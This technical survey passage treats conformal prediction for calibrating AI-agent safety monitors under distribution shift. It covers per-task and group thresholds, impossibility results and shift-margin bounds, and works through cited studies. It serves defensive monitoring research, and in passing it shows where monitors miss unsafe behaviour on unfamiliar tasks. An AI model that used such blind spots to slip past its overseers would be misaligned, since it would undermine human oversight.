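A more realistic test used WildChat+, a set of prompts from real users in chronological order, with the first half as calibration data. CoFact was below its target for the first 50 steps but came close to 90% after about step 150. Ordinary conformal prediction stayed below the target throughout.

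CoFact's theorem applies to the average error rate over the whole run, so the error rate can still exceed the target for a while after a sudden change. The gap between this average and the target shrinks as the run and the calibration set grow, unless the prompts keep changing quickly. If V is the total change between successive prompt distributions over T steps, CoFact states that the term in the bound that depends on V shrinks like (V/T)^(2/3), but its proof supports only the slower rate (V/T)^(1/3). When the distribution changes sharply at every step, V grows in proportion to T and this term doesn't shrink.

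The theorem also assumes that the likelihood ratio has an upper limit, which rules out a task with no calibration data. The simulations don't test such a task, because they draw their calibration and test questions at random from the same pool. In WildChat+, the popularity of topics changes over time, and some topics in the second half may be new. But the results are averages over all prompts, so a failure on a new topic with few prompts could go unnoticed.

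### Restricting the guarantee to familiar inputs

When some deployment inputs fall outside the range of the calibration data, the operator can limit the guarantee to the inputs that fall within it. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) does this with kernel mean matching. A selective version of the method chooses the calibration weights and the test points together, dropping test points that no reasonable weights can match. The operator decides in advance what share of the test points to keep.

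They tested it on five datasets of small molecules, where the task was to predict properties such as toxicity. The 15% of molecules least like the rest formed the test set. Averaged over the datasets and over coverage targets from 50% to 90%, ordinary conformal prediction missed its target by 24 percentage points. Weights from a logistic classifier reduced the gap to 18 points, and kernel mean matching reduced it to 11. The selective version, which kept half of the molecules, reduced it to 6.

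Part of the last improvement may come from testing on easier molecules, since the other methods had to handle all of them. The selective version was still 21 points off on one dataset, which covers whether molecules can cross from the blood into the brain. One reason may be that it keeps a fixed share of the test points. If only a quarter of them resemble the calibration data, a method that has to keep half will include many it should drop.

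Laghuvarapu and colleagues bound the coverage error by the remaining mismatch between the weighted calibration inputs and the deployment inputs, plus a term that shrinks as the effective sample size grows. Good weights therefore need to match the deployment data without putting most of the weight on a few calibration points. But the bound is too loose to certify a monitor. At 95% confidence, the sample-size term alone is 36 percentage points for an effective sample size of 305, and reducing it to one point would take an effective sample size of nearly 390,000.

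The bound can extend to inputs outside the calibration data if the distribution of scores changes smoothly from one input to the next. An operator can't check this smoothness for a new task without labels. The selective version gives no guarantee for the inputs it drops, and all the experiments are on molecules, so they don't show how well it would work on text. For a monitor, an operator could send trajectories outside the overlap to human reviewers and apply the threshold to the rest.

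### When the same action has a different label

Weighted methods all assume that the same input has the same label on every task. Suppose an agent deletes old files, which is safe in a clean-up task but destroys evidence in an audit. The monitor's input includes only the agent's actions, and the agent deletes files in 20% of its trajectories on both tasks.

If the operator calibrates on audits, where deletions count as unsafe, the set of safe scores contains no deletions. When the agent moves to clean-up work, deletions become safe and make up 20% of the safe actions. If they all score above the threshold, the false alarm rate is 20% plus 5% of the remaining 80%, or 24%. Calibrating on clean-up work and then deploying on audits causes misses. If deletions are the highest-scoring safe actions in clean-up work, a threshold set for 5% false alarms flags only the top quarter of them, so the monitor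 will miss about three quarters of the deletions in an audit.

Reweighting can't correct either error, because it changes how much a calibration trajectory counts but not its label. If the agent's actions are equally common in both tasks, a classifier can't tell calibration trajectories from deployment trajectories, and every weight is 1. An operator who relied on that classifier to detect shifts would conclude that nothing had changed.

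Adding the task description to the input can solve this problem. Deleting files for a clean-up and deleting files during an audit are then two different inputs, each with its own stable label, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. This works only if the description is enough to determine the label. If some files are under a legal hold that the request doesn't mention, the same request and deletion could be safe for one customer and unsafe for another.

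The calibration set also has to include both tasks. If it contains no audits, adding the description lets the classifier recognise audits as new, so the operator isn't misled into thinking that nothing has changed. But the likelihood ratio for audits is infinite, so the operator still needs labelled examples of them.

The monitor must also use the description, unlike the compliance detectors that Sadhu and colleagues tested, which ignored their rules. If a monitor gives file deletion the same score in both tasks, a single threshold will treat both deletions the same way, however the operator weights the calibration data. With enough labelled trajectories from each task, the operator could instead set a lower threshold for audits than for clean-up work.

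## Guarantees for each group of tasks

A monitor with an average false alarm rate of 5% can have a much higher rate on one task, as in the security-testing example. Suppose an agent does 20 equally common tasks, and the monitor flags 30% of safe trajectories on one task and 3.7% on each of the others. The average is then about 5%. If the other tasks never set off an alarm, the task with the 30% rate could make up a sixth of all safe work and the average would still be 5%. An operator who knows which task a trajectory belongs to can avoid this by giving each group of tasks its own threshold.

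### One threshold per group

Mondrian conformal prediction divides trajectories into groups that don't overlap and runs split conformal prediction separately in each. A group can be a single task or several related ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if all the trajectories are exchangeable, those within each group are too, so the rank argument also applies within each group. A new safe trajectory from any group then sets off the alarm with probability at most α, even if some groups become more common.

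Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer trajectories for setting each threshold. With 25 safe trajectories and a 5% target, the threshold is the largest of their scores. The true false alarm rate then exceeds r with probability (1 − r)²⁵, so it exceeds about 11% in one calibration in twenty. With fewer than 19 safe trajectories at the same target, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm on that group.

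| Safe trajectories in the group | Calibration trajectories above the threshold | Average true false alarm rate | Rate exceeded in one calibration in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| 25 | 0 | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| 50 | 1 | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 4 | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| 250 | 11 | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 24 | 5.0% | 6.7% |

With many groups, some will almost certainly get a bad threshold by chance. If an operator calibrates a threshold for each of 20 groups on 25 independent trajectories per group, there is a 64% chance that at least one group has a true rate above 11.3%, and on average five or six have a true rate above 5%. To be 95% confident that all 20 groups have true rates of at most 5%, the operator needs 117 trajectories per group, compared with 59 for a single group.

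Reducing false alarms on the noisy task also makes the monitor miss more unsafe trajectories. Suppose the task's safe and unsafe scores follow two bell curves with the same spread, and the shared threshold catches 90% of its unsafe trajectories. Raising the threshold until false alarms fall from 30% to 5% reduces the share caught to 56%, and only a better monitor can avoid this trade-off.

### Per-task thresholds for robots

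*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested per-task thresholds on simulated robots. At each decision, the robot's controller proposes several actions and selects one. A small neural network then estimates the risk that this action will exceed a force limit, and the robot acts only if the estimated risk is low enough. An unsafe action that goes ahead is a miss, so the threshold controls misses instead of false alarms.

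By the same arithmetic, a 5% target needs at least 19 calibration decisions per task. Singh and colleagues had about 38 for each of ten tasks. With 38, a threshold can't miss even one unsafe action in calibration, because adding one for the unseen case gives 2/39, or 5.1%, which is above the target. The table compares a single threshold with per-task thresholds over many random splits of the data.

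| Result at a 5% target | Single threshold | Per-task thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Splits within the limit, worst task | 71% | 93% |
| Splits within the limit, median task | 93% | 96% |
| Decisions on which the robot acted | 80% | 74% |
| Unsafe share of executed actions | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Task success | 71% | 69% |

Without any threshold, 8.6% of executed actions were unsafe. The thresholds for individual tasks ranged from 0.041 for handling ketchup to 0.78 for cream cheese, so no single threshold could have suited both. Setting a separate threshold for each task mostly fixed the worst task, and the robot held back slightly more often.

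The theorems in *BOKBO* state a limit on the unsafe share of executed actions, but the formula for the threshold only limits unsafe executions as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot did not act. If the robot acts on 74% of decisions and 5% of all decisions are unsafe executions, then 6.8% of its executed actions are unsafe. On a task where it acts only half the time, the figure could reach 10%. The proof also assumes that the decisions are independent, which may not be true because all 1,250 came from only 250 experimental cells. The 5% limit is therefore supported only by experiments, all of them in simulation.

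Singh and colleagues also had to define "unsafe" separately for each task. With a single force limit of 50 newtons, 45% of actions counted as violations, partly because human experts exceeded the limit in 92% of their demonstrations with butter. Setting a threshold for each task would not have helped with those labels. Basing the force limits on expert demonstrations of each task reduced the share of violations to 8.6%.

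### Trajectories in several groups at once

A trajectory can involve coding, run for many steps and use tools, all at once. The operator could make a separate group for every combination of features, but five yes-or-no features give 32 combinations, so the 500 trajectories in the running example would average fewer than 16 per combination, too few for a 5% target. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu, 2023) points out that splitting the data this way weakens the guarantee even for large groups that have plenty of data as a whole.

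*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) lets the groups overlap, calibrates a threshold for each, and gives every trajectory the highest threshold among its groups. The false alarm rate then stays within its target in every group, but it is often far below the target, so the monitor misses more than necessary.

*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) offers a less cautious solution called BatchGCP. It starts from a base threshold and adds one adjustment for each group the trajectory belongs to. If the base is 0.70 and the adjustments are +0.02 for coding, +0.08 for long runs and −0.01 for tool use, a trajectory in all three groups gets a threshold of 0.79.

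BatchGCP fits all the adjustments together by minimising the pinball loss. For a 5% target, the loss is 0.95 times the distance between a score and its threshold when the score is above, and 0.05 times the distance when it is below. Slightly raising the coding adjustment reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit for each coding trajectory above its threshold and increases it by 0.05 per unit for each one below. At the minimum, these changes cancel out, which happens when 5% of the coding trajectories are above their thresholds. The same holds for every other group, however much the groups overlap.

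A method could also meet its target in every group by raising alarms at random on 5% of trajectories. Jung and colleagues rule this out with a second algorithm, BatchMVP, which targets the right error rate among trajectories that share both a group and a threshold. It finds a group and threshold where the rate is wrong, shifts the threshold for those trajectories, and repeats. Each shift lowers the pinball loss, so the process ends.

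On census data from the ten largest US states, with groups based on race and gender, both algorithms came closer to the target within groups than a single threshold or the highest-threshold rule did. Both algorithms have high-probability guarantees for independent data, but the proofs assume that scores don't bunch up around particular values. Adding a little random noise to the scores can prevent this bunching.

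Deng and colleagues avoid that assumption by training a model on a second labelled dataset to choose which group's threshold to apply to each trajectory. Their method's excess error shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/4) for the method of Jung and colleagues, so halving the error takes four times as much data instead of 16 times. But the guarantee limits only false alarms, so a model that always chose the highest threshold would also satisfy it.

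If somebody labels every trajectory soon after it ends, the operator can also adjust the thresholds as work arrives. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes an online method, MVP, that handles overlapping groups and needs no exchangeability, even if an adversary chooses the data. For each group and narrow range of thresholds, the gap between the actual and target rates shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of trajectories with that combination. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap after 100 trajectories is ten percentage points, twice a 5% target, so a newly added group gets little protection at first.

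### Which task mixes are covered in advance

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, connect group guarantees with changes in the task mix. Let X be what the operator knows about a safe trajectory when setting its threshold, and let A be 1 if the monitor raises an alarm on it and 0 otherwise. The false alarm rate equals α for every value of X exactly when

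E[f(X)(A − α)] = 0 for every function f.

If a function f is never negative, it can describe a deployment in which each input x is f(x)/E[f(X)] times as common as in calibration, so f is a likelihood ratio up to a constant. The equation for f then means that the false alarm rate in that deployment is α. A guarantee for a class of functions therefore holds under every reweighting in that class.

If the operator chooses a class that contains only constants, the result is the usual marginal guarantee. If the class contains all sums of group adjustments, as in BatchGCP, the guarantee covers each group and every mix that such a sum can describe. For example, with separate groups for coding and browsing, the guarantee covers any future split between the two, and the operator doesn't have to estimate that split. As with group-weighted conformal prediction, safe work within each group must still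 score as it did during calibration.

Overlapping groups don't cover every mix of tasks. Suppose the class has adjustments for all trajectories, for coding and for tool use, and the four combinations of coding and tool use are equally common. The false alarm rate could be 10% for coding with tools, 10% for work with neither, and zero for the other two. The rate would then average 5% over all trajectories, over coding and over tool use. But if deployment consisted only of coding with tools, the rate would be 10%. No sum of the three adjustments describes that shift, so the operator would have to add "coding with tools" as a separate group.

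To get a guarantee without BatchGCP's assumptions, Gibbs and colleagues include the new trajectory in the fit. They treat its score as unknown, find the highest value that would not exceed the threshold fitted with it, and use that value as the threshold. Because the fit treats all n + 1 trajectories alike, exchangeability ensures that the coverage it achieves within each group also applies to the new trajectory. In their simulations, fitting to the calibration data alone, as BatchGCP does, could fall well short of the target coverage even with large samples.

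With G groups and no tied scores, the false alarm rate in a group with share p of the data is at most α and at least α − G/((n + 1)p). For example, with α = 5%, n = 500 trajectories and three overlapping groups that each contain half of the data, the rate in each group is between 3.8% and 5%. With ten groups, the bounds allow any rate from zero to 5% in a group with a tenth of the data. Adding groups therefore never pushes the false alarm rate above α, but it can make the monitor miss more of the behavior it should flag. These guarantees are marginal, which means they hold on average over possible calibration sets and not for each one.

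Gibbs and colleagues also allow much richer classes, such as all smooth reweightings. They can't guarantee exactly 5% for all of these, but they can estimate the rate each reweighting would produce. In a simulation with two bell-shaped shifts, the estimates matched the actual rates.

### A task that belongs to no group

If the agent starts working on medical records, which the calibration set lacks, Mondrian conformal prediction sets an infinite threshold for that work, as group-weighted conformal prediction can. An operator who wants to monitor it anyway might use the threshold for database work, because the two kinds of request look similar. The 5% limit then holds if safe medical trajectories score like safe database trajectories, but no theorem guarantees that similar-looking requests lead to similar scores. If medical work is like the noisy task above, 30% of its safe trajectories could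 set off the alarm.

*BOKBO* includes a small test of this kind of transfer. Singh and colleagues trained their risk predictor on seven tasks and tested it on the other three, which had caused most failures under a single threshold.

| Task left out of training | Splits within the 5% limit | Median unsafe share of executed actions | Median when training included the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato sauce | 74% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
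| Milk | 71% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| Ketchup | 42% | 9.4% | 6.1% |

Singh and colleagues count the limit as met on two of the three tasks, although all three medians are above 5%. The same predictor came close to the limit on one new task and missed it by a wide margin on another, but three tasks are too few to show how often borrowing works in general.

The operator can also describe tasks by features they share, such as tool use or permission to edit a database, and calibrate over reweightings of those features. The guarantee then covers medical work if its mix of features is a reweighting in the chosen class and if safe trajectories with the same features have the same distribution of scores in medical work as in the calibration set. The operator can check the first condition on unlabelled requests, but not the second. The second condition fails if, for example, the word "overdose" in a patient's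 notes raises the monitor's score. If medical work has a feature that never appears in the calibration set, no reweighting can reproduce its mix of features.

Duchi and colleagues apply the method of Gibbs and colleagues to whole tasks, using each task's own threshold as its score. The operator can then require that at least 90% of new tasks stay within the false alarm limit in a batch, both among tasks that use tools and among tasks that don't. This needs at least nine calibration tasks in each group and assumes that each group's new tasks come from the same population as its calibration tasks.

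The most cautious choice is to give an unfamiliar task the highest threshold of any known group. This is a heuristic, since a new task could be noisier than all the known ones, and it can cause the monitor to miss many more unsafe trajectories. In the bell-curve example, suppose all tasks have the same spread of scores and medical work turns out to be like the 19 quiet tasks. If medical work's own threshold, set for a 5% false alarm rate, would catch 90% of unsafe medical trajectories, the noisy task's threshold would catch only 51%, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. An operator who uses this rule should report how many known unsafe trajectories it misses and how many each group's own threshold would miss.

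### What no method can guarantee

Guarantees for groups are needed because no useful method can keep the false alarm rate at 5% for every individual input under all possible distributions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for inputs that vary continuously, so that the exact same input never occurs twice. A monitor with such a guarantee could raise an alarm on any given score, however suspicious, in at most 5% of calibration draws. It would therefore catch at most 5% of unsafe trajectories, no better than raising alarms at random.

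The proof starts with an arbitrary input and score. It compares the real population with a second one that is identical except that a tiny share ε of safe trajectories has exactly that input and score. In the second population, that score is the only safe one for that input, so the method may raise an alarm on it at most 5% of the time. With n calibration trajectories, the operator could tell the two populations apart with probability at most nε. This probability goes to zero as ε does, so the same 5% limit must apply to that score in the real population. The argument works for every continuous population, so a method with this guarantee is useless even where safe scores are well behaved.

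Ignoring rare inputs doesn't help much. Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee that limits the error rate to α in every possible subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction with a target error rate of αδ provides this guarantee. For a 5% limit on false alarms in every subgroup with at least 10% of safe work, the overall target is 0.5%, which requires at least 199 calibration trajectories. In the bell-curve example, a monitor that catches 90% of unsafe trajectories at a 5% false alarm rate would catch 64% at 0.5%.

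Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this. When every trajectory has a unique input, a guarantee for every possible subgroup must cover the subgroup of highest-scoring safe trajectories, which means raising the threshold for all trajectories. Specifying a limited collection of groups in advance avoids this problem.

Duchi and colleagues extend the impossibility to tasks, which they call environments. They consider a guarantee that, for any given new task, the error rate in a batch stays within its limit with probability at least 1 − α_env. Their theorem applies to prediction intervals whose width is constant within a task, which corresponds to a monitor with one threshold per task. If no task occurs twice, the intervals for almost every task must be infinitely wide with probability at least 1 − α_env. A monitor with the corresponding threshold never raises an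 alarm.

Real tasks do recur, so the version for discrete tasks is more relevant. It concerns tasks whose share of the population is small compared with 1/m, where m is the number of calibration tasks. For example, suppose there are 20 calibration tasks, α_env is 10%, and some tasks each make up at most 0.05% of the population. Any set of these rare tasks that is common enough for the theorem to apply must include at least one task that gets an infinite threshold with probability 70% or more. The calibration set will probably contain none of these tasks.

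These results show that a finite calibration set can't provide a guarantee for every input or every new task without assumptions about the distribution. They don't rule out guarantees for known tasks with enough data, for averages over new tasks, or under further assumptions, such as that similar inputs have similar score distributions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes work by Zhang and Candès that assumes the scores follow a mixture of distributions. A threshold may still work well on a new task, but the operator needs labels or an assumption to know that it does.

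### How finely to divide tasks

A separate threshold is worthwhile when safe work in one group scores very differently from the rest. If the scores are similar, the thresholds will be similar too, and the operator will have calibrated each one on less data for little benefit. With 100 trajectories in a group, the true false alarm rate typically varies by about two percentage points between calibration sets. At that size, it makes little sense to split off a task whose false alarm rate under the shared threshold is only a point or two above average.

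The operator has to choose the groups without looking at the calibration scores, for example by using a separate pilot sample. Drawing a group around the highest-scoring trajectories breaks exchangeability within that group. The monitor also needs each run's group before the run starts, so that it can apply the right threshold. The groups can therefore depend on the step limit or the tools that the agent has permission to use, but not on how long the run turns out to be.

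With the minimum of 19 safe trajectories per group, no calibration trajectory can score above the threshold, while with 100, four can. A group that is too small can share a threshold with its parent category, such as all database work, if the operator fixes this rule in advance. The guarantee then covers the parent category as a whole. The operator can also set different false alarm targets for different groups. Accepting 10% false alarms where misses are especially serious lowers the threshold and reduces the minimum to nine trajectories.

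If the guarantee must cover new tasks within each group, the earlier minimums for calibration tasks apply to each group separately. The 20 tasks in the running example are too few to divide if the average false alarm rate on new tasks must stay within 5%. They could form two groups of ten if only 90% of new tasks must stay within the limit in a batch.

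## Allowing a margin for a shift of limited size

An operator with no labels from a new task can assume that safe work on it scores about the same as safe work did in calibration, and raise the threshold to allow for the difference. Several theorems bound the false alarm rate given an assumed limit on that difference. They cover every shift within the limit, so the operator has to supply the limit but doesn't need to estimate weights.

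### The total variation bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. Let P be the distribution of safe scores in calibration, Q their distribution in deployment, and d the distance between them. "The score S is above the threshold t" is one such event, so

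Q(S > t) ≤ P(S > t) + d.

Split conformal prediction keeps P(S > t) at or below α on average over calibration sets. The average false alarm rate in deployment is therefore at most α + d.

With a 5% target and a distance of 0.03, the false alarm rate can reach 8%. To keep it within 5%, the operator calibrates at 2%. With 500 independent safe trajectories, this moves the threshold from the 476th smallest score to the 491st. The minimum calibration set grows from 19 trajectories to 49. In the earlier bell-curve example, the share of unsafe trajectories caught falls from 90% to 81%. If the distance is 0.05 or more, only an infinite threshold meets the target.

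An operator can sometimes bound the distance by counting how much safe work comes from unfamiliar tasks. If the share is 3% and scores on the rest are distributed as in calibration, the distance is at most 0.03, even if every unfamiliar trajectory sets off the alarm. The 5% limit still applies only to safe work as a whole.

### Calibration data from several distributions

The simple bound assumes that all calibration trajectories come from one distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop that assumption. The operator gives each calibration trajectory a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, gives the new trajectory a weight of 1 at infinity, and takes the weighted quantile. The false alarm rate then exceeds α by at most

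(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of all the scores and the same distribution after trajectory i and the new one swap places. Exchangeable data make every dᵢ zero. For independent trajectories, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between trajectory i and the new one. With equal weights and a distance of 0.03 throughout, the limit is about 11%, so the simple bound is better when it applies.

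The general bound is useful when some calibration data are more relevant than others. Suppose the distribution shifts by at most 0.0001 with each trajectory, and each trajectory gets 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one. The excess is then at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or two percentage points. On Australian electricity data with a 90% target, weights of this kind raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%.

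After a sudden change, the excess is at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of labelled trajectories since the change. This bound is 37% after 100 trajectories and 5% after 300. At the start of a new task, k is zero and the bound is 100%.

### Other measures of the shift

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the likelihood ratio over the calibration distribution. The operator chooses f and a radius ρ, and the method finds a threshold that holds for every score distribution within that radius. This is just a stricter quantile of the calibration scores. For f(w) = (w − 1)²/2, a threshold with a false alarm rate of a in calibration has a worst-case rate of

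a + √(2ρ × a(1 − a)).

(The preprint gives this formula for (w − 1)², but the 2 should be dropped in that case.) Here 2ρ is the variance of the likelihood ratio. With a variance of 0.01, the operator has to calibrate to a 3.2% false alarm rate to keep a 5% target. In the earlier example, where browsing grew from half of the work to 90%, the variance was 0.64. The operator would have to calibrate to about 0.34%, although the actual false alarm rate at the old threshold was only 8%. If a new task can produce scores that were impossible in calibration, the divergence is infinite.

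Cauchois and colleagues also propose a way to choose ρ. They search the validation data for large subsets of inputs with unusually high scores, and set ρ large enough to maintain the target coverage on those subsets. They reason that future data may differ from today's about as much as parts of today's data differ from each other. They tested this on new versions of standard image benchmarks, which other researchers had built using the original collection procedure. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% on the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% on the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. The robust method covered more on both, and its answer sets were not much larger. However, a careful copy of a benchmark is a much milder change than a new task. Cauchois and colleagues also say that the right level of robustness remains an open question.

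Total variation distance counts changes in the scores that are irrelevant to a threshold. Suppose a monitor's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an update makes it report three decimals instead of two. Nine in ten of the new scores are values that never occurred before, so the total variation distance is about 0.9. But the share of scores above any threshold changes by less than half a percentage point. The largest such change across all thresholds is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses this distance to give bounds that are generally tighter than those based on total variation.

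*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) bounds this distance in turn by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. Even a small Wasserstein distance can allow a large rise in false alarms. If scores are evenly spread, a shift could lift the 14% of trajectories just below the threshold to just above it. Those trajectories would move by 0.07 on average, so the average over all trajectories, the Wasserstein distance, would be only about 0.01, but the false alarm rate would rise by 14 percentage points.

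*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) limits the shift with two numbers, ρ and ε. The scores of a share ρ of the trajectories may change by any amount, and the rest may change by at most ε. *When Environments Shift* (2026) explains that ρ makes the quantile stricter and ε is added to the threshold. With ρ = 0.03 and ε = 0.02, an operator with a 5% target calibrates at 2% and then raises the threshold by 0.02. An operator could estimate ε for small changes, such as a new log format, by reformatting the calibration trajectories and scoring them again. Reformatting can't provide an estimate for a new task, because a new task isn't a small change to an old one.

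| Measure of shift | What the operator supplies | Example for a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | One distance | At 0.03, calibrate at 2% |
| Swapped trajectories | A weight and a distance for each calibration trajectory | At 0.02 throughout with equal weights, calibrate at about 1% |
| f-divergence | The function f and a radius | At a variance of 0.01, calibrate at 3.2% |
| Wasserstein | The average movement of scores and a limit on how tightly they bunch | At 0.001 with evenly spread scores, calibrate at about 0.5% |
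| Lévy–Prokhorov | A share ρ and a movement ε | At 0.03 and 0.02, calibrate at 2% and add 0.02 |

The same reasoning can apply to the population of tasks. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) allows the population of clients in a network to shift by a limited f-divergence. For a monitor, tasks would take the place of clients. If the population of new tasks is within a total variation distance of 0.03 of the population the calibration tasks came from, running hierarchical conformal prediction at 2% keeps the average rate on new tasks within 5%. Running it at 2% instead of 5% raises the minimum number of calibration tasks from 19 to 49.

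### Why the size is hard to supply for a new task

The distance between two tasks is usually close to 1 when measured on raw text. If every medical request mentions a patient and no coding request does, that difference alone makes the distance 1 and the limit on the false alarm rate 100%. More generally, if a classifier is given equal numbers of prompts from two tasks and identifies the task with 99% accuracy, the distance is at least 0.98.

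The distance between score distributions can't exceed the distance between trajectory distributions, and may be much smaller, because a score is a single number that ignores most of the text. A monitor might score safe medical work and safe coding identically, but checking this requires safe trajectories from the medical task. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, an operator needs about 2,050 independent trajectories to be 95% sure of the whole distribution of safe scores to within three percentage points. Nineteen are enough to calibrate a separate threshold for the task at a 5% target, so an operator with enough labels to measure the shift no longer needs the bound.

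The operator can use unlabelled scores in place of labelled ones if they assume that nearly all work on the new task is safe. If at most 1% is unsafe, the distribution of all scores is within 0.01 of the distribution of safe ones. However, this assumption is about how much of the work is unsafe, which the monitor is supposed to help the operator find out.

### An estimated distance from GSM8K to other test sets

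In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) report both the theoretical limit and the actual result for a shift between sets of questions. Their method trains language models by sampling several answers to each question, and uses conformal thresholds to decide when to stop sampling. Coverage is the share of questions whose correct answer scores within the threshold. They calibrated on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a target coverage of 88%, then tested on two harder mathematics sets and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

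| Test set | Estimated distance | Minimum coverage under the bound | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

The error rate on GPQA-Diamond was 29.6%, about two and a half times the 12% target. Coverage still stayed above the limit every time, and Fayyazi and colleagues take this as confirmation that the thresholds are robust in practice.

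The theorem also needs an upper limit on the distance between the full distributions or between the scores, but the researchers estimated the distances from three features of the questions: how often the model solved them, how much the length of its responses varied, and how many words the questions shared with the calibration prompts. A distance based on a few features can be smaller than either of those distances. On the full text, grade-school arithmetic and graduate-level science are so easy to tell apart that the distance would be close to 1 and the minimum coverage zero. The estimate also needed labels, because computing a solve rate requires the correct answers.

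The reported coverage of 70.4% on GPQA-Diamond is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the model's solve rate as a strict upper limit on coverage. The method sets its allowed error rate at the share of questions the model fails to solve in 32 attempts, plus five percentage points. For GPQA-Diamond that came to 48%, so the model solved about 57% of the questions. The model in the shift test had been trained differently, but it would be surprising if practising grade-school mathematics raised its solve rate on science questions by 13 points.

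### Calibrating on the model's own labels

Pseudo-calibration replaces the missing labels with a classifier's own predictions. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove a lower limit on its coverage under three assumptions. Each class must be as common in the new data as in the old. Within each class, the inputs may move only a limited distance. And the classifier's margin, which is how far the correct class's score is ahead of the best wrong one, must change by at most L for each unit that the input moves. Coverage is then at least

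1 − α − (loss on the old data) − Lρ,

where ρ is the average distance that inputs move, and the loss counts wrong answers in full and narrowly correct ones in part.

The loss term appears because the classifier's prediction always has the best score of any label. When the prediction is wrong, the calibration set receives a score that is too good, which makes the threshold too strict. Siahkali and colleagues therefore developed a source-tuned version that loosens the threshold by assigning random labels to inputs on which the classifier is uncertain. They set the uncertainty cutoff using labelled data from the old distribution.

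They tested both versions on images with altered appearance and added noise. The target was 80%, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Dataset and noise level | Coverage, old labelled data | Coverage, predicted labels | Coverage, source-tuned | Average set size, source-tuned | Average set size, true new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72% | 78% | 90% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 24% | 33% | 53% | 2.27 | 5.52 |
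| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 76% | 70% | 90% | 1.46 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30% | 29% | 78% | 4.84 | 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75% | 42% | 93% | 15.23 | 5.76 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56% | 26% | 86% | 24.56 | 17.05 |

Plain pseudo-calibration, which uses predicted labels as they are, did worse than the old threshold on both CIFAR datasets. The source-tuned version came much closer to the target. However, it overshot at mild noise, with answer sets up to almost three times as large as necessary, and fell far short on the noisiest MNIST digits. Siahkali and colleagues prove that it never covers less than plain pseudo-calibration, but not that it reaches the target.

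For a monitor, the simplest equivalent would be to treat every trajectory below the old threshold as safe and recalibrate on those. Suppose 30% of safe medical trajectories score above the old threshold. The monitor would label them unsafe and leave them out of the calibration set. A new 5% threshold, set on the remaining 70%, would flag another 3.5% of safe medical trajectories and raise the false alarm rate to 33.5%. The assumptions also fit a monitor badly. A noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but safe medical work is not a slightly distorted version of safe coding, and unsafe behaviour may be more common in one field than in the other.

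### Stating how large a shift the threshold can absorb

The bounds are still useful if the operator reports the size of the shift as a condition. For a threshold calibrated at 2%, the operator could write: "The false alarm rate stays within 5% if the distribution of safe scores shifts by a total variation distance of at most 0.03." This statement is true even if the operator knows nothing about the new task. The best available way for readers to judge whether 0.03 is large is to compare it with the shifts between known tasks, which the operator can measure by holding tasks out of calibration.

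By that standard, 0.03 is very little. In the robot tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, the maximum-score threshold with a 25% target had an average false alarm rate almost 24 percentage points higher on unseen tasks than on seen ones, so the distance between the two score distributions was at least about 0.24 on average. With a shift that large, the total variation bound can't guarantee a false alarm rate of 20% at any calibration target. Yet the threshold calibrated at 10% had an average false alarm rate of 15.6% on the unseen tasks, well below 20%, because the scores shifted less around that higher threshold.

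An operator can avoid some of this pessimism by stating the condition at the threshold in use: "The 5% target holds if safe work on a new task sets off this alarm at most three percentage points more often than in calibration. Of 20 known tasks held out in turn, 16 met this condition, and the worst exceeded the limit by eight points." Measuring such small differences takes more data than the running example has. With 25 safe trajectories per task, one false alarm is a 4% rate, and even with 500, the measured rate has a standard error of about one point when the true rate is 5%. The 16 out of 20 describes only the tasks the operator chose to test. To treat it as the chance that the next task will meet the condition, the operator must again assume that new tasks come from the same population.

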